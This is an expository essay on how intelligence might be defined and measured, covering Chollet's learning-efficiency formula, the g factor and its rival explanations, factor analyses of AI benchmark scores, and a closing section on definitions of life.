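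If the shortest rule that fits the training also works in the test, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score. Someone who worked out a simple physical law from a long table of exact measurements, and then used it to predict new ones, would get no credit. Yet finding the simplest rule can be the hardest part of a problem, and there is no general method for doing it. The formula does not count this difficulty, so it departs from the ordinary idea of intelligence.

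### The same skill from different starting points

Suppose three programs reach the same skill at a new board game, and the shortest solution is again 1,000 bits long. For simplicity, assume that ω and θ are both 1 and that training always succeeds.

The first program's developer hand-coded 800 bits of the solution. The program gets another 100 from practice and has to work out the last 100 by generalising. The second program starts with only 100 bits, gets 500 from practice and has to work out the other 400. The third also starts with 100 bits but learns slowly, so it needs to see the same information repeatedly, and its experience adds up to 1,900 bits.

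| Program | Built-in knowledge (B) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hand-written | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally, but by Chollet's formula the quick learner is about six times as intelligent as the hand-written program. Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score in two ways, because it raises B and leaves less to generalise. An enormous table of correct answers would have a B close to 1 and a GD close to 0, so it would score almost nothing however well it played. This result fits the view that looking up answers isn't intelligent.

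Chen raises several objections to defining intelligence as learning efficiency. One is that the definition would make AI systems far more intelligent than people, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. This objection doesn't work against Chollet's definition, because memorising involves almost no generalisation. Chen also says the definition assumes unlimited data, but Chollet's formula gives a system a lower score the more data it uses.

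Chen also objects that many studies find children learn better than adults, so this definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Whether children learn better depends on the scope. They may pick up a language more easily, but few would learn accountancy faster than their parents. Still, the formula also counts an adult's greater knowledge against her, so it might well rank many children above adults, which most people would find strange.

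Chen's best objection is that learning curves can cross. Suppose one student reaches 80% on a test after 10 hours of study and 95% after 100 hours, while another reaches 80% after 20 hours and 95% after 60. The first is the more efficient learner if the pass mark is 80%, and the second if it is 95%. Chollet's formula gives an answer in each case because it includes a required level of skill for every task, but he calls this threshold subjective, and changing it can reverse the ranking.

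### Where the tasks come back

The scope and the values also affect how systems rank. If one system is better at learning spatial puzzles and another at learning word puzzles, their ranking depends on how much each kind counts, just as it does with averages of skill. Chollet acknowledges that the values set a "subjective frame of reference", and says that someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human life. His formula, like the Legg-Hutter measure, depends on a reference machine too, because it uses program lengths, which vary with the machine.

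In practice, he restricts the systems as well as the tasks. The formula can in principle compare two systems that start with different knowledge, but nobody can fully measure what a system knows. Chollet therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar built-in knowledge, and takes human infants as the standard. He relies on a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, according to which people are born with assumptions about four things:

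- objects, which hold together, persist and affect each other only by contact
- agents, which act to achieve goals
- small numbers, which one can compare, add and subtract
- basic geometry, such as distance, direction and being inside something

He used these assumptions to design a test called ARC, which leaves out language and other learned knowledge. He admits that psychologists haven't established exactly what people are born with, so a test built on this list could unintentionally favour or handicap humans.

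Chollet's definition clearly satisfies one of the four meanings of "task-independent", because it refers to a process and not to performance. It also avoids listing tasks, but only by leaving the scope unspecified, and it can't rank any two systems until someone specifies it. The ranking can change when the tasks or their weights change. The formula also doesn't identify what inside a system makes it a good learner, since it uses the system's internals only to determine what the system knew at the start.

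### The case for a human scope

Chollet thinks that measuring intelligence requires a human frame of reference, and that a scale for all possible intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's, is a mistake.

Chollet compares the mind to the human body. People evolved to run on the African savannah, yet they can climb Mount Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. In that sense the body is very general, but it can't survive in most of the universe, including the surface of Venus and the atmosphere of Jupiter. He argues that the mind, too, can do far more than it evolved to do but only a small part of what is conceivable.

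He gives some evidence for this. When people have to find the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, they quickly find one that is close to the best possible. When they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than they would by following the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four. He suggests that people solve such problems with perceptual abilities that evolved for finding their way around.

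So human intelligence isn't a sample of a universal ability that one could measure on a neutral scale. Chollet adds that people wouldn't recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities had nothing in common with their own. People seldom call an octopus's camouflage or a market intelligent, for example, though both adapt well to changing conditions.

This is a good argument that somebody has to choose a scope, but a weaker one that the scope has to be human. A biologist comparing crows with octopuses could reasonably choose problems that matter to both. Chollet's more modest claim is that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully approach at present. That is more plausible, but it leaves open how much each human task should count, which matters because people lead very different lives.

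### Adaptation, prediction and self-organisation

Chollet's formula measures how well a system uses information. It leaves out how much computing time, energy or risk the learning involves, though he says one could add terms for these. The AI researcher Pei Wang, by contrast, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and computing power, may have to respond before it has finished thinking, and can meet problems nobody prepared it for.

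A traveller finding her way around a foreign city is intelligent by this definition. A program that sorts lists isn't, because it follows the same procedure every time and already has everything it needs. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, isn't intelligent either, because it has unlimited computing power.

Chen objects that adaptation-based definitions in general include too much. Some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades (microscopic animals) can survive freezing and high pressure, but people attribute little or no intelligence to either. Wang could answer that a tardigrade doesn't learn to survive freezing. A more serious objection is that Wang's definition doesn't specify how well a system has to adapt, so it includes both a physicist and a worm that slowly learns to avoid an electric shock. To judge which is more intelligent,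 and by how much, somebody has to choose particular environments in which to compare them.

Prediction may look like a better candidate, because almost any problem requires it. Chen gives the example of a student who leaves home 30 minutes before class and finds after 20 minutes that she is only halfway there. She predicts that she will be late, starts running and arrives on time. If she could not predict what running would achieve, she would have had no reason to choose it over anything else.

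Accurate prediction isn't enough, though, because someone who stayed in a dark, silent room could predict nearly everything about to happen without showing much intelligence. Chen's own definition, the extended predictive hypothesis, therefore combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. The student has both abilities. A program that forecasts the weather perfectly but can't use its forecasts would have only the first, so it presumably wouldn't count as intelligent.

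The word "benefit" has the same problem that Chen finds in "adaptation", which means a survival advantage for an animal but has no such obvious meaning for a machine. Getting to class on time is a benefit for the student, but somebody has to specify what counts as a benefit for a machine, and that amounts to setting it a goal. If there are several goals, somebody also has to decide how to weigh them against each other. Chen argues that prediction can explain how systems learn, adapt and earn rewards. It may well do so, but explaining how systems achieve goals doesn't determine which goals count.

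Weinbaum and Veitas try to define intelligence without relying on goals. They use "open-ended intelligence" to mean the process of self-organisation that first forms intelligent agents, their goals, and the boundary between them and their surroundings. They offer it as a complement to the usual concept, which takes an agent and its goals as given. Their main example is natural evolution. Nobody gave evolution the problem of flight, and we can state that problem only in hindsight, after birds have solved it. They think evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does.

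Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a way to measure such a process. The measure combines how strongly the parts of a system depend on each other with how many different states the whole can be in. Four lamps that switch on and off independently can form 16 patterns, but nothing coordinates them. If one switch controls all four, the coordination is complete, but there are only two patterns. Weinbaum and Veitas look for a balance between these extremes. A collection of parts that act independently has no open-ended intelligence, and they call this case "stupid". However, they don't give the function that combines the two quantities, so the measure can't yet rank most systems.

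A bigger problem is that Weinbaum and Veitas count galaxies, rivers and chemical compounds as intelligent, though usually in a limited form, and see no merit in a sharp line between cognitive and non-cognitive systems. If nearly everything with some organisation is intelligent to a degree, the word no longer identifies the property people wanted to understand when they compared a person with a chess engine. Their definition comes closest to avoiding any choice of tasks, but only by changing the subject, which was Strawson's objection to explications in general.

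### Does intelligence belong to the agent alone?

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) think that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, other people and the physical surroundings. They think most definitions locate it in the wrong place. They compare the agent and its context to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not individually.

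Barack and Jaegle imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. One finds his way around Manhattan with a notebook. Another has no notebook but eventually gets to a museum because the streets form a regular grid. The third has lost his phone in a forest and can only wander at random. They argue that one can't say how well such a man navigates without saying where he is and what he has with him.

Barack and Jaegle make the same point about a maths exam. A student with a calculator has to enter digits correctly, while a student without one has to do the arithmetic, so the two exams call for different mental operations. They conclude that these are different tasks and that intelligence is always particular to a task. They count getting the highest average on a large collection of tests as one more particular task. They infer that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible.

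One objection is that a disposition can depend on something outside the thing that has it. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Likewise, the man could depend on his notebook without it being part of the intelligent system. Barack and Jaegle answer that something belongs to the intelligent system if it matters for a particular type of task but not for all types. This rule excludes oxygen, which the man needs for everything he does, and includes the notebook, which helps him specifically with finding his way. They admit that the rule doesn't settle every case.

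They argue that some features can vary without changing the system, just as x varies along a straight line whose slope stays the same. A change of context, such as from morning to evening, therefore doesn't always create a new system that one can't compare with the old one. But they don't say which features can vary, and the calculator example depends on that. If having a calculator is one of them, there is just one student, and it makes sense to ask how she does across both exams.

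A definition based on learning still depends on context. Suppose Ana needs 10 hours of practice to pass the exam with a calculator and 40 hours to pass it without one, while Ben needs 20 and 25. Which of them learns faster depends on whether calculators are allowed. Teachers and textbooks matter too, and Chollet says that a system shows more intelligence if it gets better training. His formula averages over possible courses of training, but their probabilities depend on the setting in which the system learns.

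The formula also requires a boundary between the system and the task. If a student's calculator is part of the system, its ability to do arithmetic is built-in knowledge, which counts against the system. If the calculator is part of the task, the solution no longer has to include arithmetic, so that ability doesn't count against the system. The same student with the same calculator can therefore get two different scores.

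Learning does reveal something that exam results don't. Two students may get the same mark today, even though one can pass only with a calculator and the other could quickly learn to manage without it. We find out more about a person, and less about their context, from how they would cope if the context changed than from a single result.

Barack and Jaegle go further and call the intelligence of different agents incommensurable. Their argument doesn't support such a strong word, and they allow comparisons once someone has chosen a measure and said which contexts count. Many ordinary dispositions can be compared in the same way. How well a substance dissolves depends on the liquid and the temperature, but chemists can still say that sugar is more soluble than chalk in water at 20 degrees. Similarly, "Ben learns faster than Ana" is incomplete until we specify a measure and a mix of exams. If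 the measure is average hours of practice per exam, he learns faster whenever more than 40% of the exams ban calculators.

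## Does a common factor in test scores show a single general ability?

Ana and Ben's ranking depended on the mix of exams because each did better on a different kind. The mix would matter much less if people who did well on one kind of test usually did well on the others too. Psychologists have found that this is roughly true of human test scores, and many explain it by a single general ability. The pattern is even stronger in the scores of AI models. But the same pattern can also arise without a single general ability.

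### What Spearman found

In *“General Intelligence,” Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared how pupils at an English preparatory school ranked in several subjects, in music, and in telling which of two tones was higher. He used correlations to measure how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation can range from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, through 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1, when they agree perfectly.

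Every pair of rankings correlated positively. The correlation was 0.83 for classics and French, 0.64 for English and mathematics, and 0.51 even for music and mathematics. Spearman also found that classics had the highest correlations with almost every other ranking, followed by French, and so on down to music. A single common influence would produce this kind of order. If three tests correlate with the influence at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and have nothing else in common, multiplying each pair of these numbers gives the correlations between the tests, which are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The test with the strongest link to the influence therefore has the highest correlations with the others.

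Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now use the name g for the statistical factor that summarises these correlations. Spearman's evidence was thin, since only 33 boys completed the test with tones, but later research has confirmed that such correlations exist. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer reports that mental tests correlate positively across many populations and cultures. Researchers still disagree about whether the correlations come from a single ability or from a group of functions.

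### How to extract a factor

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely people's scores are spread. The total variance is then 3. The correlations form a table:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
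|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted total of the three scores that spreads people out the most, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Its variance is its eigenvalue. Here all three tests are alike, so they get equal weights. Each row of the table adds up to 2, which is the eigenvalue, so the first component accounts for two thirds of the total variance of 3. Two further components account for the other third, with a variance of 0.5 each.

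For k tests that all correlate at r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r. With twelve tests and the same correlation of 0.5, it is 6.5, or 54% of the total. A share of the variance therefore means little unless one also knows the number of tests. The share also depends on the method. The first component includes some of what is peculiar to each test, while factor analysis in the strict sense counts only what the tests have in common. In the earlier example, the common factor would account for half of the variance rather than two thirds.

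Krakauer reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human data. More importantly for a task-independent definition, he cites a finding that when psychologists independently put together different sets of tests, the resulting g scores correlated above 0.95. So g gives nearly the same ranking when the tester changes the tasks, which neither average reward nor learning efficiency could guarantee.

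The common factor in people's test scores arises from how their abilities happen to be related. If three programs each got a perfect score on one of three tests and scored zero on the other two, every pair of tests would correlate at −0.5. There would be no general factor, and any of the programs could come first if its own test got enough weight. The choice of tests matters for people too. Ten chess exercises would probably produce a strong common factor, but few would call it general intelligence.

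### The same correlations without a single ability

The simplest explanation of the three-test example is that each score is an equal mixture of one general ability and something specific to the test. This gives correlations of 0.5, but so do two other explanations.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued from 1916 onwards that the mind consists of many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds, people differ equally and independently in each, and every test adds up 50 of them. Two tests chosen at random share about 25 bonds, half of what each uses, so they correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis would find g, but only because the tests overlap. Thomson called g "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon" (quoted in Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*).

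In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues report three objections to this explanation from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests are strongly related to g, although they should use few bonds. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate more than tests that look alike. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the loss of widely shared bonds should affect many. Tredoux adds that Thomson meant the bonds only as an illustration, and that his model amounts to Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. Test scores alone can't settle which model is right. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary conclude that the two are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different things about the brain.

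Van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A better memory, for example, makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. They took their equation from biologists' models of species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all the other abilities j.

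Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the help it gets from the others, Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every ability had a limit, the level it would reach without help from the others. They drew these limits independently, with an average of 3, so someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. When the abilities didn't interact, their final levels were uncorrelated. When each ability helped every other a little (M = 0.05), the abilities grew to about 12 on average and correlated at about 0.5. A model with one common factor fitted the results well, although the simulation contained no such factor.

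Solving the equation for this case shows why. Each ability ends up proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. The abilities correlate because they all depend on that sum, which differs from person to person. The sum predicts how well someone does overall, and a defender of g might call it the general ability, but it isn't a single thing that a neuroscientist could find or a drug could improve. One person may have a high sum because of memory and another because of language.

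Mutualism predicts that being good at one thing should speed up later growth in another, while the simplest g theory doesn't. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more at vocabulary. A mutualism model explained these changes better than a g model. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, got the same result with 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also used simulated data to check that their method would have favoured a rival model if the rival had been true.

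These results are good evidence that abilities support each other as people grow up. They don't rule out a general ability as well, since each study looked at only two abilities and neither was an experiment. Better schools, for example, might improve both abilities. But g is now only weak evidence for a single underlying cause, because at least two other mechanisms would produce it.

### A fact about differences

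g describes how people in a group differ from each other. If everyone had identical abilities, test scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations between them and no g. Each person could still hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new game. If everyone became twice as good at everything, the correlations would stay the same.

Therefore, g can't show what makes one person generally intelligent. Everybody needs a heart to run, but if all hearts were equally good, they wouldn't explain why some people run faster than others. Similarly, an ability that all humans share to the same degree might be essential to general intelligence but contribute nothing to g. A person's g score only measures where she stands relative to the others who took the tests, and as the mutualism model shows, two people can have the same score for different reasons.

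The same caution applies to animals. Krakauer cites a 2003 study by Matzel and colleagues as evidence of a g factor in mice, and a 2017 review by Burkart and colleagues that extends the dispute over correlation and cause to many species. Mice have a g factor if those that learn one task quickly also tend to learn others quickly. That doesn't make a mouse as general as a person, or even show that mouse g and human g have the same cause. Comparing species is a separate question, because species with larger brains might do better on most tests even if scores on different tests were uncorrelated within each species.

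### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers apply the method to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the mental tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has already learned. Krakauer, however, reports that they settled on achievement because they found little sign of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which was strongly related to all ten of its benchmarks.

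| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the effect of release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The methods differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but all are above the usual human range. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a smaller 2023 study, of 29 models, with less clear-cut results. It found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). These factors correlated with each other, and the largest, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the variance the tests had in common.

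Of these analyses, only Krakauer's follows the factor over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. For eight benchmarks, he could calculate the correlation between every pair using at least five models. All 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. His main analysis uses five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, and the 19 models with scores on all five.

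Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone would make scores correlate. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. Krakauer therefore calculated how far each model was above or below the trend for its date and repeated the analysis on those differences. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so a model that was above the trend in one subject was usually above it in the others.

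He then compared models from two periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes this fall to developers taking different approaches, such as specialised training for programming, after a period when they all built larger versions of much the same thing.

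Another possible explanation is that correlations usually shrink when a group becomes more alike. Height, for example, predicts weight fairly well among all adults but hardly at all among people between 180 and 182 cm tall. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the later models were closer to the top of the scale and probably closer to each other. With only seven models in each period, one or two unusual models could also make a large difference. For the period from September 2024, Krakauer reports 64% on four of the benchmarks, but this figure comes from four models, and he accepts that it can't support a statistical conclusion. He found no statistically significant second factor in any of the analyses he could test.

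Two of Krakauer's other findings also seem weaker than he suggests. After removing the first component, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, and he infers that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to almost zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average remaining correlation to be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. The positive correlations that remained, between advanced science and competition mathematics (0.59) and between programming and school arithmetic (0.53), are more informative.

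He also emphasizes that the component's weights "rotated" by 6.4 degrees when he added the model DeepSeek V3. But the old and new weights have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical, so the change would barely affect how the models rank.

Krakauer thinks a claim that models are approaching AGI should mean that one component increasingly dominates the correlations between their test scores. This doesn't work if general intelligence means succeeding across a broad range of problems. If ten models all had perfect scores on every test, the scores would have no variance for a component to explain, so by his standard the models would show no general intelligence. The share of variance that one component explains measures how consistently models differ from each other across tests, not how broad a range of problems each model can solve.

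A common factor is more useful as a reason to summarise many scores in one number. Krakauer drew on benchmark results collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes such a summary, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When benchmarks correlate as strongly as they do in Krakauer's data, most reasonable ways of combining them will separate strong models from weak ones. But if scores follow a bell curve, about one pair of models in five will come out in opposite orders on two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.82. The models in most of those pairs will have similar scores, so a single number is least reliable for comparing the best models with each other, which is often the comparison people want.

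### Why do the models' scores correlate?

Size is an obvious possible explanation. In the 2023 study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so size statistically accounts for about half of the variance in that factor. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing returns, and concluded that other characteristics must be involved.

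Training data could also produce a common factor. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. The overlap can't by itself explain why some models do better than others, but differences in the amount and quality of the text can. A model that has learned from more and better text will know more history, chemistry and programming. As in Thomson's explanation, many small pieces of knowledge would raise scores on many tests without any general ability. Schooling has a similar effect on people.

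Developers' aims may also affect the scores. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at, and a company with enough money can work on all of them at once. The scores would then rise together because of the company's budget. Nothing equivalent affects people's test scores on anything like this scale.

Finally, the benchmarks may overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own result partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer's data show how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. When he added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, to his five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62% (an eigenvalue of 3.73 out of 6). Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, so some of the drop may come from the change of models. Still, programming, which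 had been one of the benchmarks most closely tied to the general factor, was only weakly related to it in the larger set.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. Researchers could make progress by training many models that differ in only one respect, such as size or the mix of training text, which psychologists can't do with people.

### Would a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

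People who can repeat long strings of digits backwards tend to do well on other mental tests, so psychologists include this task in intelligence tests. A high score is evidence of general ability in a person, but not in a simple program that can reverse a million digits and do nothing else.

Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it for two groups if members with the same level of the underlying ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose people's expected score on a vocabulary test is 20 points plus 10 for each unit of verbal ability, and language models' is 60 points plus 2 for each unit. A person with 4 units and a model with none would both be expected to score 60. Someone who used the human formula for the model would conclude that it had as much verbal ability as the person.

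To check for invariance, researchers would give the same tests to many people and many models and see whether each test had the same baseline and the same relation to the common factor in both groups. The analyses of AI models above can't test this, because they contain no human scores. A strong factor in each group separately isn't enough, because the two factors could have different causes and rank the tests differently. This is a problem for anyone who interprets a model's IQ score, or its score on a test battery based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (a classification of human abilities), as they would a person's.

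*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims that a general factor in language models has nothing in common with human g. It presents this as a theorem, in which the models' factor depends on correlations in the training data, the constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and the way models split text into pieces. But it doesn't prove that these are the only causes or that none of them has a human counterpart. People's scores, for instance, also depend on what they have read and been taught. More usefully, the paper reports that eight models all got full marks on a 50-question knowledge test. The test may have been too easy, or the answers may have been in their training data. Either way, it couldn't reveal differences between the models, although such a test may separate people well.

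Invariance matters when someone uses a program's score on one set of tasks to infer how it will do on others, because the evidence for that inference comes from people and may not apply to programs. An employer who only wants to know whether a program can add up invoices can test it on invoices without considering invariance.

### Generality without a hidden ability

If a common factor can have so many causes, perhaps one should measure breadth directly and stop looking for what lies behind it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue for this. They separate three assumptions that people make when they test AI models for intelligence. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well across many tasks, stability that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and realism that a hidden property called intelligence explains the results. They think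 evaluation needs only generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q.

Here f(M, t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task.

They are right that this definition doesn't mention a hidden ability. We can find out whether a person can cook, argue and play chess without a theory of why she can. Their argument from simplicity is also reasonable. If overlapping demands between tasks can explain the correlations, we don't also need to assume a single intelligence.

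Part of their evidence is less convincing. They show that models with higher scores on ARC, Chollet's test, don't always rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. But two tests can share a common factor and still rank many pairs of models in opposite orders. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the three-test example, this happens for about one pair in three.

The larger difficulty is that rankings depend on Q, just as rankings under Legg and Hutter's measure depend on its weights. Dhar and colleagues say that a tester only needs a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but the sample has to be representative of Q. Their own thought experiment has this problem. Three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who assumes stability trains a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The engineer who pursues generality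 succeeds at all three sports, but all three are in Q, and nothing in the experiment suggests that this robot could play a sport outside Q, such as tennis.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, such as whether a model fails at easy tasks or only at hard ones. They therefore add a measure based on ψ(h), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' curve of average success against difficulty. They calculate how widely its successes spread around their average difficulty h̄,

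S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

and define generality as 1/S. This formula has a strange consequence. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond, while another solves everything up to difficulty 4. The first gets a generality of 1.22 and the second 0.43, although the second can do everything the first can and more. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would count both as perfectly general. The formula also rewards failure. If an agent became half as likely to succeed at every difficulty, its generality would go up by about 40%.

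A better formula could fix this, but the measure would still depend on Q. ψ(h) is an average over the tasks at each difficulty, so it can change with the mix of tasks, although Dhar and colleagues claim that sorting tasks by difficulty makes the measure stable when the distribution changes. If half of the tasks at some level are chess problems and half are recipes, a chess engine succeeds at about 50% of them. If the tester removes the recipes, its success rate rises to nearly 100%.

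Their advice to test on many tasks is sound. If a tester draws tasks at random from Q, the uncertainty about a model's overall average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks halve it. But they also treat adding questions per task as a way to reduce this uncertainty without limit, which is too strong. Another 10,000 chess questions would measure chess ability very precisely but give no information about cooking.

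A tester who samples from Q can estimate performance on the rest of Q without explaining the scores, but people usually want to know how a system will do on problems that nobody thought to include. To predict that, they need some reason to expect success on one task to carry over to another. The reason could be a single general ability, but it could also be overlapping skills or abilities that support one another. A strong common factor is some evidence of such a connection among the tasks already tested, but the connection may not extend to the next task. In Krakauer's data, general knowledge and programming scores were closely correlated on the older benchmarks, but scores on MMLU-Pro, the harder knowledge test, had a correlation of just 0.04 with programming scores.

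## Why is there no agreed definition of life?

Life is another everyday concept with no agreed definition. A five-year-old can tell living things from lifeless ones, as Rennard (2004) remarks in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, yet scientists and philosophers have proposed perhaps thousands of definitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*. Most of the well-known ones rest on metabolism, self-production, evolution or a list of properties. They all fit ordinary plants and animals well, but run into trouble with a few cases, such as mules, fire, crystals, dormant seeds and computer programs that copy themselves.

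### Metabolism and self-production

In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how an organism avoids decaying into an inert state. His answer was metabolism. An organism eats, drinks and breathes, and uses the matter and energy it takes in to keep itself going. A mule does this, so it is alive under a definition based on metabolism.

But a candle flame also draws in wax and oxygen, gives off waste and keeps roughly the same shape while the molecules in it constantly change. The philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba note that crystals are a problem for the related idea that life is a matter of thermodynamics (*Defining ‘Life’*, 2002). A growing salt crystal, for example, builds a highly ordered structure out of a disordered liquid.

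Defining life by metabolism can also exclude dormant seeds. Chemical activity in a dry seed can fall almost to nothing for years, but most people would call the seed alive because it can still sprout. Requiring only the capacity to metabolise would include seeds, but it would also include an unlit match, which has the capacity to burn, unless one can say why burning isn't metabolism.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a more demanding idea, autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, which in turn keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that they can keep working. Maturana and Varela held that a system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic in physical space.

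The mule passes this test too, and the salt crystal fails because it doesn't make the ions it consists of. A self-copying program fails because it has no body to produce and maintain. Rennard objects that Bénard cells, the regular circulating patterns in a liquid heated from below, are autopoietic but clearly not alive. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a component, because the currents sustain one another but don't produce the molecules of the liquid. One proposed remedy is to require that the system also contain a description of itself, as a cell does in its DNA. Rennard finds this useful but ad hoc. The added requirement also doesn't help with the seed, which has DNA but makes almost no new parts while dormant.

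### Darwinian evolution and the mule

In 1994 a NASA panel suggested defining life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Darwinian evolution needs a population whose members reproduce, differ from one another and pass on some of their differences, including some that affect survival and reproduction. Fire seems to fail this test, because a flame's colour and heat depend on what it is burning rather than on the flame that lit it. According to *Q&A: Life, synthetic biology and risk*, the panel used "self-sustaining" to mean only that the system doesn't need an intelligent keeper to feed it, so the system can still eat.

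The best-known objection to defining life by the ability to reproduce and evolve is that this would exclude mules, which are almost always sterile. It would also exclude many other organisms. *What Is Life?*, a review from 2024, describes a symposium whose participants agreed almost unanimously that the essence of life is the ability to reproduce. By that standard, a rabbit on its own is not alive, because it needs a mate to reproduce.

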